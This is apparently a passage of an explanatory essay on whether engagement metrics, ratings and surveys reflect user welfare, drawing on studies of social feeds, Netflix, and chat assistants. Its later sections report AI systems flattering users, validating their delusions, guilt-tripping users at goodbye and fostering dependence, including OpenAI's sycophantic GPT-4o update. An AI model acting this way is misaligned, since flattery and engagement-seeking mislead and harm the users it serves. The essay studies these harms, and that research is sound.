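Self-control problems account for 31% of use (48 of 153 minutes) and habit formation for 49% (75 minutes). These shares overlap because temptation increases use partly through habit, so removing both would cut use by 65%, not 80%. Only the 31% is overuse by the participants' own standards, because habits can also benefit people.

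A company couldn't correct its engagement figures by subtracting the 31%, because the effect of temptation varies widely between people. In their 2026 update, Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Two people with the same watch time may therefore want to watch very different amounts.

The experiment gives some support to Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users foresee how their visits will go. Participants without the tool or the payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people foresee three quarters of their temptation.

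There are several reasons to treat the 31% as approximate:

- The model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as the habit fades, but in fact it shrank slightly.
- The researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although most users with limits could get extra time after a short delay. Most of their alternative assumptions imply a larger share.
- The surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Simply offering the tool would probably have done less.
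- About half of the time that the limits freed went to other apps on the same phone.
- The experiment began early in the pandemic, which most participants said had increased their phone use.

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse costs each user $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. They stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it, and they cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to American users. The $4.62 covers only time that people would not have chosen in advance and excludes any other effects of the habit on their lives.

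### What Twitter's ranking amplified

If people engage with things they don't want, a feed that ranks by engagement should show them more of those things. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see posts like each one when they used Twitter.

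Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from people's decisions about whom to follow. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, calculated from the chronological posts.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
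| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the posts that the engagement ranking selected overall, but they liked its political selections less than the most recent political posts. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent and stated preferences conflicted for political posts. Engagement seems to have been a weak but positive guide to what people wanted from other posts.

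Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty posts per person by what people said they wanted. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but most of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty posts, so a larger pool might have offered more civil posts from the other side.

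These findings fit the idea that people react to posts on impulse and then wish they hadn't seen them. They would also fit users who argue with opponents deliberately, or who give researchers the answer that sounds more respectable. The audit can't show whether users' preferences adapted to the feed, because it observed each person at only one point in time. By 2023 many participants had presumably used the ranked feed for years, and it may have influenced both whom they followed and what they said they wanted.

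A newer audit examines which kinds of engagement are to blame. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express values the users held themselves (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking favoured had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication Republicans showed a slight match instead.

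People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the system then shows them more. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour contain only 961 actions by 149 people, about 7% of them replies. If they are right, the company could reduce the problem by changing one weight. The loop would also make the feed steadily more one-sided without any change in the user's taste, so in the records it could look like preference amplification even though the user disliked the posts as much as before.

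Changing how a feed is ranked doesn't have to reduce users' enjoyment. A two-month experiment compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a feed that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower (Northwestern University, 2026). The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### What a careful estimate of engagement covers

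Engagement can also be hard to attribute to recommendations. A woman who watches a thriller that Netflix recommended might have found it anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the viewing that recommendations cause from the viewing that would have happened without them. Most of the team worked at Netflix, and they used the viewing records of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025.

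In the researchers' model, each user either watches one of about 7,000 titles on a given day or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's tastes, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix varies its recommendations partly at random to learn, which lets the researchers estimate the bonus separately from users' tastes. They checked the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for randomly chosen groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

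Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The researchers simulated what would happen to it if Netflix replaced its current recommender:

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

They also found that recommending a title triples an average user's chance of watching it, and that the effect is much larger for users the system chooses to recommend it to.

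This is strong evidence that personalised recommendations get people to watch more. Yet Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations are worth to users. They expect that subscribers who stay longer are generally better off, but note that recommendations can work in several ways, with different implications for welfare. The bonus in their model combines all of these without distinguishing between them. Part of the 12% could come from people who hear of a film they love, and part from people who meant to go to bed but saw something hard to resist.

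Their measure does have the advantage that moreish content inflates it less than it would inflate hours watched. It counts days with some viewing, so one film counts the same as a binge until two in the morning. This makes it closer to the decision to open the app, as described by Kleinberg and colleagues, than to the length of a session.

In the Netflix model, as in the one Allcott and colleagues fitted to phone use, past choices can affect later ones, since a user's tastes can depend on everything she has watched before. But the Netflix researchers wanted to predict choices, and did not try to separate the effect of past viewing from lasting differences between users. Someone who watches four sports documentaries in a row may be acquiring a taste for them or revealing one she always had. The viewing histories also come only from people who used the current recommender. A subscriber who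 had spent those years choosing from a list of popular titles might have come to like other things, and we cannot tell from the estimated 12% whether the list or the recommender would have left her better off.

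## Engagement metrics in chat assistants

A long chat can mean that the assistant is failing, or even that the user is annoyed. Someone who asks a chat assistant how to descale a kettle may send one message if the answer is good, but six if it is wrong. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a study of companion apps that respond to a goodbye with lines such as "I exist solely for you", notes that angry users might stay to complain or to correct the chatbot.

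Partly for this reason, companies also look at whether users come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company instead considers whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, too, visits reveal more about user welfare than session length does, but only if the visits are deliberate.

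Developers of smaller assistants also measure how many users return. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes training signals that favour replies after which users are likely to keep talking. The developers judged the chatbots partly by how many users were still returning up to 30 days later. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports that an improved assistant for sports data received 1.36 times as many questions per user as the old one, and that more users returned exactly a week after their first visit. The comparison was between July and October, so the sporting calendar may explain part of the increase.

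### How Meta predicts engagement

Meta tests changes to its assistant in A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. Each test takes seven days and uses up a limited supply of users. To decide which changes to test first, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, built a system that predicts the result:

1. They trained a classifier on past conversations to predict, from a conversation and the assistant's reply, whether the user would start a new session within six hours of the current one ending.
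2. Each new version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 prompts, taken from real conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the average is compared with that of the current version.
3. A formula combines the difference in scores with three other facts known in advance, including whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the current one. The team fitted the formula to earlier A/B tests, so that it predicts the change in engagement among real users.

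They then fixed the formula and checked it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. In 68 of them, engagement clearly rose or fell over the seven days. The formula predicted a clear change in 75 comparisons, and 58 of these predictions were correct. Its precision, the share of its predictions that were correct, was therefore 58/75, or 77.3%. Its recall, the share of real changes that it correctly predicted, was 58/68, or 85.3%. The F1 score combines the two:

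F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + real changes) = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A system that made one prediction and got it right would have 100% precision but an F1 of only 2.9%. Using the classifier's score without the formula produced 72 predictions, of which 24 were right, for an F1 of 34.3%. In 31 cases, this method predicted a rise when engagement fell, or the reverse, which the formula never did.

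| Comparisons | F1, classifier score alone | F1, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| 35 between models in different capability tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| 78 between models in the same tier | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier alone almost always got the direction wrong. It had learned which replies tend to come before a user's return, but not necessarily which replies cause it. For example, people with a big project might receive long replies and also come back soon, even if reply length had no effect. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, information about the tier was enough to correct every such error.

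Meta mainly uses the system to choose between training checkpoints of a model and between system prompts. These are mostly comparisons within a tier, where the formula may be no better than the classifier alone. Li and colleagues made every prediction before they knew the results, but only decided afterward to separate comparisons within a tier from those between tiers.

Even a perfect F1 would show only that Meta can predict engagement. Li and colleagues write that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and that a return within six hours does not show whether the assistant was useful. Suppose a woman asks for a spreadsheet formula. She might return two hours later because it worked and she wants another, or because it gave the wrong totals. Either return counts as a success, but if she needed nothing else and doesn't open the assistant again until next week, that counts as a failure.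 A company could learn more by checking whether people come back with a new problem or the old one, though this still wouldn't show how the assistant affects the rest of their lives.

Li and colleagues want Meta to use the predictions only to decide what to test, and to base launch decisions on A/B tests and human review. But the A/B tests in their study also measure engagement, so the reviewers have to catch any change that raises engagement but harms users.

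### An update that won its A/B test

In April 2025, reviewers at OpenAI noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but the company launched it anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that OpenAI had tested several versions on some of its users. Four employees said users preferred the responses from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too extravagantly.

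OpenAI released HH on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after complaints about its flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the launch "the wrong call" and acknowledges that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem. Users had returned more often to HH and rated it more highly.

This one case doesn't show that return visits usually favour the worse version. Many users also noticed the flattery at once, so it isn't a particularly good example of slow, unnoticed effects. Some of the other people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe are better examples. They came back every day for hours while ChatGPT agreed with their delusions, and a daily-return metric would have counted them among the product's successes. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.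 That number is tiny compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and the cases don't establish how often the assistant caused the crisis.

Return visits remained important at OpenAI. In October 2025, after the company introduced a safer default model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

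### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between wanting, the drive to seek or continue an experience, and liking, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually go together, since people mostly return to things they enjoy, but one can occur without the other. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that the brain's dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking. According to their theory, drugs can cause a lasting increase in the sensitivity of these systems in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without liking it more.

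A gap between wanting and liking is different from temptation. A man who watches clips until midnight against his own plan may enjoy all of them. A woman might talk to her chatbot for half an hour each evening, just as she planned, but enjoy it a little less every month. Engagement metrics would not show this decline, because liking affects them only if it changes what people do.

How much people use a product is still somewhat related to how much they enjoy it. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, a study of social networking sites, how much people liked the sites explained 5.3% of the variation in time spent on them, and how much they wanted to use the sites explained another 2.1%. People who reacted more strongly to the sites' logos also reported wanting to use the sites more, but not clearly liking them more. They checked the sites more often but didn't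 spend more time on them. These links are weak, but they suggest that how often people visit may partly reflect urges that don't show up in total time. If the same is true of assistants, return visits are less deliberate than OpenAI's reasoning requires.

### A month with a friendlier or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wanting and liking separate when people talk to an AI for a month. The researchers created versions of one model that differed in how much their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. A language model represents a conversation internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, to add to or subtract from them. Adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it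 made them less likely.

Researchers created five versions of Llama 3.1, a model released by Meta, by multiplying a steering vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. With positive multipliers, the model's replies contained more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. With negative multipliers, its replies were colder and more formal. Users could not easily undo the steering by asking the model to behave differently, although this often works when a developer sets a model's style through written instructions.

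The 2,028 participants were UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of the model, and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most outcomes. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

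| Outcome | Difference for relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, 20th session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
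| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

"Engaging" here is a rating on a scale that starts at "boring", so it measures liking and is not an engagement metric. The relationship-seeking AI's rating fell by 0.17 points per session, while the relationship-avoiding AI's rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from people liking the relationship-avoiding AI more. Helpfulness ratings were about the same for both and stayed stable over the month. A company that chose between the two after a single conversation would have overestimated how much more people would later enjoy the relationship-seeking AI.

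Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, by asking participants each week how sad they felt that their conversations were over. This distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for relationship-seeking AI. They also asked participants, before and after the month, how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Relationship-seeking AI increased this likelihood, and talking about emotional topics increased it by 7.5 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, neither had a clear effect a month later. The increase looks like taste adaptation, though people may also have learned something about AI companionship that they could not have learned in one session.

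Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking diverged. This is true of how they changed over time, but less true of how they differed between versions. In the 20th session, people still found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging and were sadder to stop. Both measures peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5 rather than at the most intense one. So in the last week, ranking the versions by wanting would still have favoured the ones that people liked more.

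Sadness at an ending is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and a student can be sad to finish a course she enjoyed but has no urge to repeat. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a deepening friendship would feel better understood over time. In the study, participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with relationship-seeking AI.

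The study also included a test that didn't rely on ratings. At the end, researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session. But there was no clear difference overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

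### Did the conversations do people any good?

Relationship-seeking AI left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation than relationship-avoiding AI did, by 2.5 points out of 100, but its effect on mood faded over the month. After four weeks, surveys of depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference between the two. The estimates are precise enough that a difference in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely.

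This comparison shows only that the friendlier versions were no better for people's health than the colder ones. Finding out how participants would have fared without any AI would require an experiment in which some people abstain. The group with only one session is the closest substitute for people who abstain, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to that study or the longer one. People who debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health afterward than the one-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations, but those who discussed emotional topics did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken up time people could have spent on something better for them.

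Besides making the model friendlier, the steering vector made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of multipliers. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect on participants came from friendliness and how much from sycophancy.

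### Is engagement uninformative for everyone?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by combining ratings of how engaging and how likeable the AI was, and wanting by separation distress. The table covers all five versions.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

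Almost a quarter of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, the pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. But the largest group, 45.2%, came to both want it and like it more. For every 23 people who talked to relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one more showed the dependency pattern. That is a difference of only about four percentage points, so most people who showed the pattern would probably have done so with relationship-avoiding AI too. The difference was about twice as large, one in 11, between relationship-seeking AI on emotional topics and relationship-avoiding AI on political ones.

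In the table, 66% of people who came to want the AI more also came to like it more (45.2 out of 68.2), compared with 43% of those who came to want it less (13.8 out of 31.9). If use followed wanting exactly, a rise in someone's use would make it more likely, though far from certain, that they were enjoying the AI more. For 23.0% of people, use would go up as enjoyment went down. A usage log can't show who these people are, so a company would have to ask users whether they still enjoyed the conversations.

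This estimate is rough. It is based only on the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to dislike the AI. Sadness about the study ending may also have moved some people into the "wanting rose" column. More importantly, the researchers paid participants to talk to the AI on a fixed schedule, so the trial measured how much people said they wanted it, not how much they would have used it by choice. Researchers could measure voluntary use by giving participants free access afterwards and counting their visits.

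Enjoyment is also only part of welfare, and the trial gives some support to the argument that engagement can miss a product's effects on the rest of a person's life. People were sadder to stop talking to the relationship-seeking versions and more interested in future companionship, but they were no healthier. If those feelings had led people to use the assistant more, a company would have seen higher engagement without any gain in health. However, the trial doesn't show that engagement would be the same for a helpful and a harmful assistant, because people's health didn't clearly differ between the two kinds of model.

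### Frequent use of a mental health assistant

A better test would measure both how people chose to use an assistant and how their lives went afterward. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a chat assistant for mental health support, for four weeks. Users rated their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction, and reported how many days they had left home in the past week. All four measures improved. Life satisfaction, for instance, rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0–10 scale.

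The study had no control group, and Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that users might have improved anyway. People may be most likely to download such an app when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later without it.

The team also tested whether four engagement metrics predicted how users were doing after four weeks, adjusting for how they were doing at the start. The number of messages sent did not significantly predict any of the four outcome measures. Days of use, number of sessions and total minutes predicted all four, but each explained only about 1% of the remaining variation. Someone who used Ash on ten more days than another user would be expected to rate her life satisfaction about 0.27 points higher.

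Van Swearingen and colleagues infer that regular use matters more than the number of messages, because some people need only short exchanges. This seems plausible, and it fits OpenAI's decision to watch returns instead of time spent. But the number of messages was also positively related to every outcome, and its relationship with life satisfaction narrowly missed even the usual threshold for significance. It did predict one other rating, how far users felt they and Ash were working towards shared goals. A user's sense of working well with an assistant can therefore grow with the number of messages even if her sleep and relationships do not clearly improve.

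People who stopped using Ash before the fourth week could not complete the final questionnaire, so the study excludes those who left because they felt better and those who left because Ash wasn't helping. Causation could also run the other way, since someone whose life is improving may find it easier to keep up a routine. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two report payments or funding from it.

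Studies of other assistants have found the opposite relationship. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the 28-day ChatGPT study, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that people who used companion chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep using them more, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. Unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more often, so these correlations don't show that heavy use is harmful, just as the Ash results don't show that regular use is beneficial.

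The differences may come from the products, the users or the way researchers measured use. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that developers can train an assistant like Ash to improve users' lives outside the app, whereas general-purpose models are commonly designed for engagement. A company can't assume that a relationship found for one assistant holds for another. It would need to measure how its own users fare before treating return visits as evidence of benefit, and measure again after an update that changes why they return.

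## Satisfaction ratings and surveys

Companies can also ask users what they think, and the Twitter audit showed why this is worth doing. Users liked the political posts in the ranked feed less than the most recent ones, even though the ranking kept them on the site longer.

Users' ratings depend on what the company asks them to judge. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one reply. At the end of a chat, she may rate the whole session, and in a survey she may judge whether her time on the product last month was well spent. In a life satisfaction survey, she rates her life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

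### Which question to ask

In the habit example, two people use a product equally although the habit improves one life and damages the other. Suppose that their use has settled and that both answer every question honestly and accurately:

| Question | User with the good habit | User with the bad habit |
|---|---|---|
| What did this week's use add? | 2 | 2 |
| How much better off are you than if you had never started? | 3 | −1 |
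| How is your life going? | 3 | −1 |

Both users give the same answer to the first question because, given their existing habits, skipping the week would leave each of them worse off by 2. Ratings of a reply or a session are closest to this question. Users could interpret a question about the product as a whole either way. If asked whether an app is good for him, the second user might imagine a week without it and say yes, or imagine never having installed it and say no.

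He can answer the life question without knowing what the app has done to him, because he only has to notice that he is tired and unhappy. But his answer also reflects his job, his health and his marriage, so a company would need many users to detect the effect of one product. It would also need a baseline, such as ratings from before people started using the product. The results also depend on when the company asks, since both users are better off in their first week than they were before, and the second does not fall below his starting point until the third week.

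### When the scale shifts

The life question works only if users keep using the scale the same way. If a welfare of 0 corresponds to a rating of 5, and each unit of welfare to one point, the user with the bad habit should go from 5 to 4. But he may come to think that everybody is tired these days, and his ideas of the best and worst possible lives may both drop by a point as a result. He will then answer 5 again, although he is worse off.

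Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe such changes with a simple formula:

reported satisfaction = (actual satisfaction − k) / d

Here k is how far the whole scale has shifted, and d is the factor by which it has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. If the scale shifts up by 2, someone whose actual satisfaction is 8 reports 6. If it stretches by 10% instead, she reports 7.3. In the example of the tired user, k is −1.

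To detect a shift, researchers can ask people to rate their past again. If the tired user remembers how he felt before he started but uses today's scale, he will give that time a 6. He originally gave it a 5, so the scale has shifted by a point, and we can correct his present rating:

5 + (5 − 6) = 4

Health and education researchers call this a then-test, and they call the change in meaning a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, but in interviews they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic.

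Prati and Senik apply the method to American surveys. In 1959, people rated their lives 6.58 out of 10 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated the present at 6.81 and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Satisfaction rose by 0.23 points according to the original ratings and by 0.89 according to the recalled ones. Faulty memory explains some of this gap. When Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, people recalled their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. Subtracting this error leaves a rise of 0.77, if the scale shifted but its units stayed the same size.

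Changes in how people use a rating scale could also hide harm. Ukrainians' average life rating was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but ratings corrected for such changes fell significantly after the Russian invasion.

The correction assumes that people remember how they felt, and taste adaptation makes this doubtful. Suppose a woman rated her life 6 before she took up cooking videos. She still rates it 6, but now rates the earlier time 4. The formula gives her a corrected rating of 8, a gain of two points. But perhaps she was just as happy then, and the old evenings seem dull only because she now judges them by her taste for cooking. In that case she feels no better than before. Prati and Senik acknowledge that both explanations fit the same data and that no study has definitively separated them. They work out what follows if the scale has changed, but do not claim that this is the whole explanation.

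Other methods don't rely on memory. Researchers can ask people to rate the life of an invented person, described in a short text called an anchoring vignette, and see whether their ratings change over time. But people may fill in missing details from their own lives. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) adds questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. People's general tendency to give higher or lower numbers, together with how much of the scale they used, accounted for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. A company could ask users to rate circles before and after six months on a feed. If their circle ratings rose, the company should discount a rise in their life ratings. But this test would not detect a change only in what people expect from life.

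Behaviour can also help show whether people have come to report their happiness on a stretched scale. *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* points out that if they have, the link between their reported unhappiness and their big life decisions should weaken. For an app, the equivalent would be a weaker link between low ratings and cancellations, though a stronger habit could also cause that.

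*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 150 studies of how often response shifts occur among patients. Of these, 130 found at least one shift, but the studies tested about 32 possible effects each, and only 16% of the tests found a shift. When people changed how they used the scale, the typical effect was between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which is small but large enough to hide the kind of effect that researchers look for in chat assistants. The review also covers changes in people's priorities in life. In research on feeds, such a change is taste adaptation, so removing it from the ratings would mean choosing the user's earlier priorities over her present ones.

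### Thumbs-up for risky conversations

Reply and session ratings have a more immediate problem, because users may approve of a conversation that is bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have such an effect. They distinguish three kinds:

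- Reality distortion potential is the risk that the assistant will give someone false beliefs. In a severe case, it confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking it whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential arises when she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write in a breakup message.

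A language model rated how serious each case was. Reality distortion potential was the most common kind rated severe, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

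Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of each kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't simply the result of people rating more generously when they discuss their relationships.

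The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. When users seemed to have taken on false beliefs, ratings were again above average. When they seemed to have acted against their own values, ratings were well below average. This is unsurprising because the researchers identified many of these users by their regret. In the December conversations, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most of the users who had adopted a false belief still held it. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a harm that the user has noticed, but someone who has just become convinced that her family is spying on her may be grateful for the help and rate it highly.

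These ratings don't prove that users liked the risky parts, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. A conversation with the potential for harm may also cause none. For example, a man who asks for help with a difficult message may get one that expresses exactly what he means.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could instead reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People hand decisions to doctors, parents and mentors all the time, and the researchers do not regard deference as disempowering in itself. If users want somebody else to decide, a high rating may be an accurate sign that they got what they wanted. Whether this was good for them depends on why they wanted it. A woman who is tired of deciding what to cook loses little by letting the assistant decide. But if she lets it judge her marriage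 because she believes it knows her husband better than she does, her preference rests on a belief that may be false, as Norma's did when she chose the wrong box.

High ratings matter more if developers train on them. Many developers use a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The model was therefore less biased toward such replies than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from them.

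### How OpenAI read its ratings

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o gave such ratings more weight by including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

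OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't asked them to check for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI withdrew the update because early use and feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. The updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

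Users rated the model highly and then complained about it within days, possibly because a compliment that pleases someone once can grate by the twentieth time. A rating of a single reply won't capture that change. The complaints may also have come from a minority. If 5% of users had disliked the flattery, the average rating in a test might hardly have changed, but with 500 million weekly users, that would have been 25 million people. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people give it to advice they wanted to hear as well as to good advice.

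In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. In its second account, it added that it would also use a different kind of evidence, blocking a launch over worrying impressions from testers even when A/B tests looked good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would have helped with this update if people tire of flattery, but not if they keep enjoying it.

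### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 1,364 American adults, randomly assigned to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to a group with no AI. The sycophantic version agreed with users, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned what users said. Participants who had an AI talked to it 12 times in three weeks about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

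After their sessions, people with the sycophantic AI felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic AI, although no version remembered earlier conversations. A developer that followed OpenAI's plan and tracked satisfaction with the assistant for three weeks would still have chosen the sycophantic version.

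The results were different when participants were asked about the rest of their lives. People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people, and there was no clear sign that they felt less understood by them. Emotional well-being was no better or worse with the sycophantic AI than with the other two.

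Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effortless understanding from an AI raises people's expectations of human relationships. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic AI expected it would take more effort to make a friend or relative understand it. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked it through enough.

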